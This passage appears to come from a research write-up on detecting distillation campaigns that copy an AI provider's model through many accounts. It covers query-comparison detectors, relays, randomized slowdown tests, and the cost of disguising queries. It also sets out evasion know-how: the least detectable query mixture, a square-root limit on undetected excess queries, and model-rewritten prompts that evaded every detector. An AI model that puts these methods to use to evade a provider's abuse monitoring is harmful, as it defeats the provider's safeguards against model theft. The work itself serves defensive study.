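Multi-outlier selection partly solves this by examining more groups, but no realistic threshold kept its false alarm rate near 1%. The best threshold gave a 5% false alarm rate in populations of about 5,000 to 7,500 accounts, where it caught 53% to 100% of undisguised campaigns and 3% to 10% of padded ones. Khilar found no usable detector for attacker shares of 2.5% or below. Dividing the population into small windows did not help, because each window then held only one of the attacker's accounts and every detector missed it.

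All of these tests used 50 attacker accounts. A campaign with thousands of accounts would form a much larger block in the matrix, so it might be easier to find at the same share. The tests don't show whether this kind of monitor would have caught the campaigns Anthropic reported.

The matrix was much more useful once the provider had linked some of the attacker's accounts by other means. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar added the 50 accounts most similar to them and recovered 96% to 100% of the attacker's accounts in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. The test again used optimistic thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign. The result still suggests that comparing queries could extend the account linking Anthropic says it already does.

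### When benign groups send the same queries

Better algorithms might fix the problem of choosing a group, but they can't distinguish groups that send the same queries. Suppose a benign group appears in a fraction π of weeks, independently of other traffic, and its queries have the same joint distribution as those of the attacker's accounts. A week with an attack then looks just like a benign week in which the group appears. If the false-alarm rate is at most α,

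detection rate ≤ α / π

For α = 1% and π = 20%, the detection rate is at most 5%. In 1,000 benign weeks, the detector can raise at most ten false alarms on average, and 200 of those weeks contain the group. Even if all ten fall in those 200 weeks, the detector flags only 5% of them, and therefore only 5% of the attacks.

When such a group appears in 1% of weeks or fewer, the formula gives no useful limit at α = 1%. The limit also applies only to the evidence the detector uses, so payment data might still separate groups whose queries are identical.

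Relays are the most serious case because their customers are real users who write the queries, so the operator doesn't have to invent or collect natural-looking questions as an ordinary distiller does. If each account's traffic has the same joint distribution as ordinary users' traffic, no detector can distinguish the two from queries alone.

Real relays may not achieve this. An account that carries several people's conversations could change subject more often than one person would, and a relay that forwards only valuable requests would have an unusual mix of topics. Anthropic says, for instance, that DeepSeek relayed requests from selected users of certain coding tools. Khilar did not simulate relays, so how much such differences would help detection is unknown from this work.

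### Slowing down a group at random

A provider can also test a suspicious group of accounts by interfering with it. Anthropic reports that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Khilar proposes testing for this response by slowing down a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether similar accounts become busier.

Tossing a coin for each of 12 weeks gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible schedules, or 4,094 without the two in which every week is the same. The provider calculates the difference in the other accounts' traffic between slowed and normal weeks, then recalculates it as if each of the other schedules had applied. If 20 of the 4,094 schedules give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 20/4,094, or about 0.005.

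The provider chose the schedule at random, so drift and benign coordination can't invalidate this p-value. In simulations where about half of the attacker's accounts were in the flagged group, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the group. It also flagged 82% to 98% of benign teams that did the same, for example because their software automatically switches accounts. The test takes about three months, and any honest customers in the flagged group get slow service in the meantime.

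### The least detectable mixture

An attacker without a relay has to choose what to send. Suppose a share p of benign queries would be useful for training the copied model, and the attacker wants a larger share c. Khilar shows that the mixture closest to benign traffic, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, consists of

- useful queries drawn at random from the useful queries that benign users send, with probability c
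- other queries drawn at random from everything else that benign users send, with probability 1 − c

The attacker changes how often useful queries occur and nothing else. Any other change, such as more formal wording or a preference for geometry, would give the provider extra evidence. With only these two kinds of query, the divergence formula from the previous section becomes

d = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/(1 − p)]

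Khilar found that mathematics made up 1.48% of WildChat queries, which gives d = 1.42 for a campaign that is half mathematics. A provider that knew which accounts to watch could expect an alarm at α = 1% after about three queries, by the formula for detection delay in the previous section. But Khilar's detectors caught a campaign like this in at most 4% of the unseen weeks. They had to find the accounts first, and many real users also concentrate on one subject.

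Hollowed selection ranked the campaign's attack windows above benign ones with an AUROC of 0.97, though few attack windows passed the threshold. Part of this separation may be an artefact, because Khilar built the attacker's accounts from many users' prompts, which made them less focused than real people's accounts. Even campaigns of random real prompts had an AUROC of 0.88.

### The square-root law

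If the attacker wants only slightly more useful queries than benign users send, d is approximately (c − p)²/[2p(1 − p)]. Over n queries, an excess of m useful ones means c − p = m/n, so the total evidence is

n × d ≈ m² / [2p(1 − p)n]

A sequential test with a false-alarm limit of α needs about ln(1/α) of evidence. Setting the two equal gives the largest excess that stays below this level:

m ≈ √[2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α)]

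At 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, n is 19,680. With p = 1.48% and α = 1%, the excess m is about 51. Benign users would send about 291 mathematics queries in the same number of queries, so the attacker can send about 342. Quadrupling the campaign to 78,720 queries only doubles the excess, to about 103. This is the square-root law, which researchers first developed for hidden messages. As an attack gets longer, surplus mathematics queries can make up a smaller share of its total.

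The limit of 51 assumes that the provider knows which accounts to watch and that benign users' queries are independent draws with a stable share of mathematics. Real providers know less, so attackers can do more without being detected. For example, they can make each account look like one of the few benign users who ask mostly about mathematics. Khilar found that 0.25% of weekly accounts in WildChat were of this type, or 250 in a population of 100,000. Because that number varies by chance, about 14 extra accounts could go unnoticed over twelve weeks even if the provider classified every account correctly. At 33 queries a week each, the average in Khilar's campaigns, they would send about 5,500 queries, most of them about mathematics. That is far more than 342 but still tiny compared with the campaigns that Anthropic reported.

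### What imitation costs the attacker

One reply to these limits is that an attacker who imitates ordinary users learns less. Liu and colleagues' adaptive attackers, for example, ended up with less accurate copies. Khilar measured the loss by training SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, on the questions and answers each campaign would collect. The model initially solved 3.5% of GSM8K problems. Its score rose by these amounts:

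| Queries | Undisguised mathematics | Half padding | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 points | 3.9 points | 48% |
| 3,000 | 10.4 points | 7.6 points | 27% |
| 10,000 | 15.9 points | 12.1 points | 24% |

The attacker paid for the padding queries, which taught the model no mathematics. The least detectable mixture did worse, with a gain of 2.2 points from 3,000 queries.

Khilar then had a language model rewrite mathematics problems in the style of WildChat users. A classifier classified only 395 of the 5,000 rewrites as real. A campaign that reused the most convincing ones evaded every detector. It gained 4.4 points, or 42% of the 10.4 points gained from undisguised questions, and no other undetected campaign kept a larger share.

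This is evidence of a real effect, but the 42% figure is very rough. It comes from one small model, one benchmark and two training runs per campaign. The test had 400 problems, so 4.4 points is about 18 problems, and chance could easily change a score by two or three points. The answers came from existing datasets instead of a live model. The rewriting model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably imitate users better.

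The loss from padding also depends on what the copied model can already do. Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small model, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions and no more from 900, probably because it already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format. Padding did not measurably reduce its gain. For such a model, even the 342 useful queries that the square-root law allows would be more than enough. A relay also avoids this loss, because its customers supply natural questions, some of which are bound to be useful.
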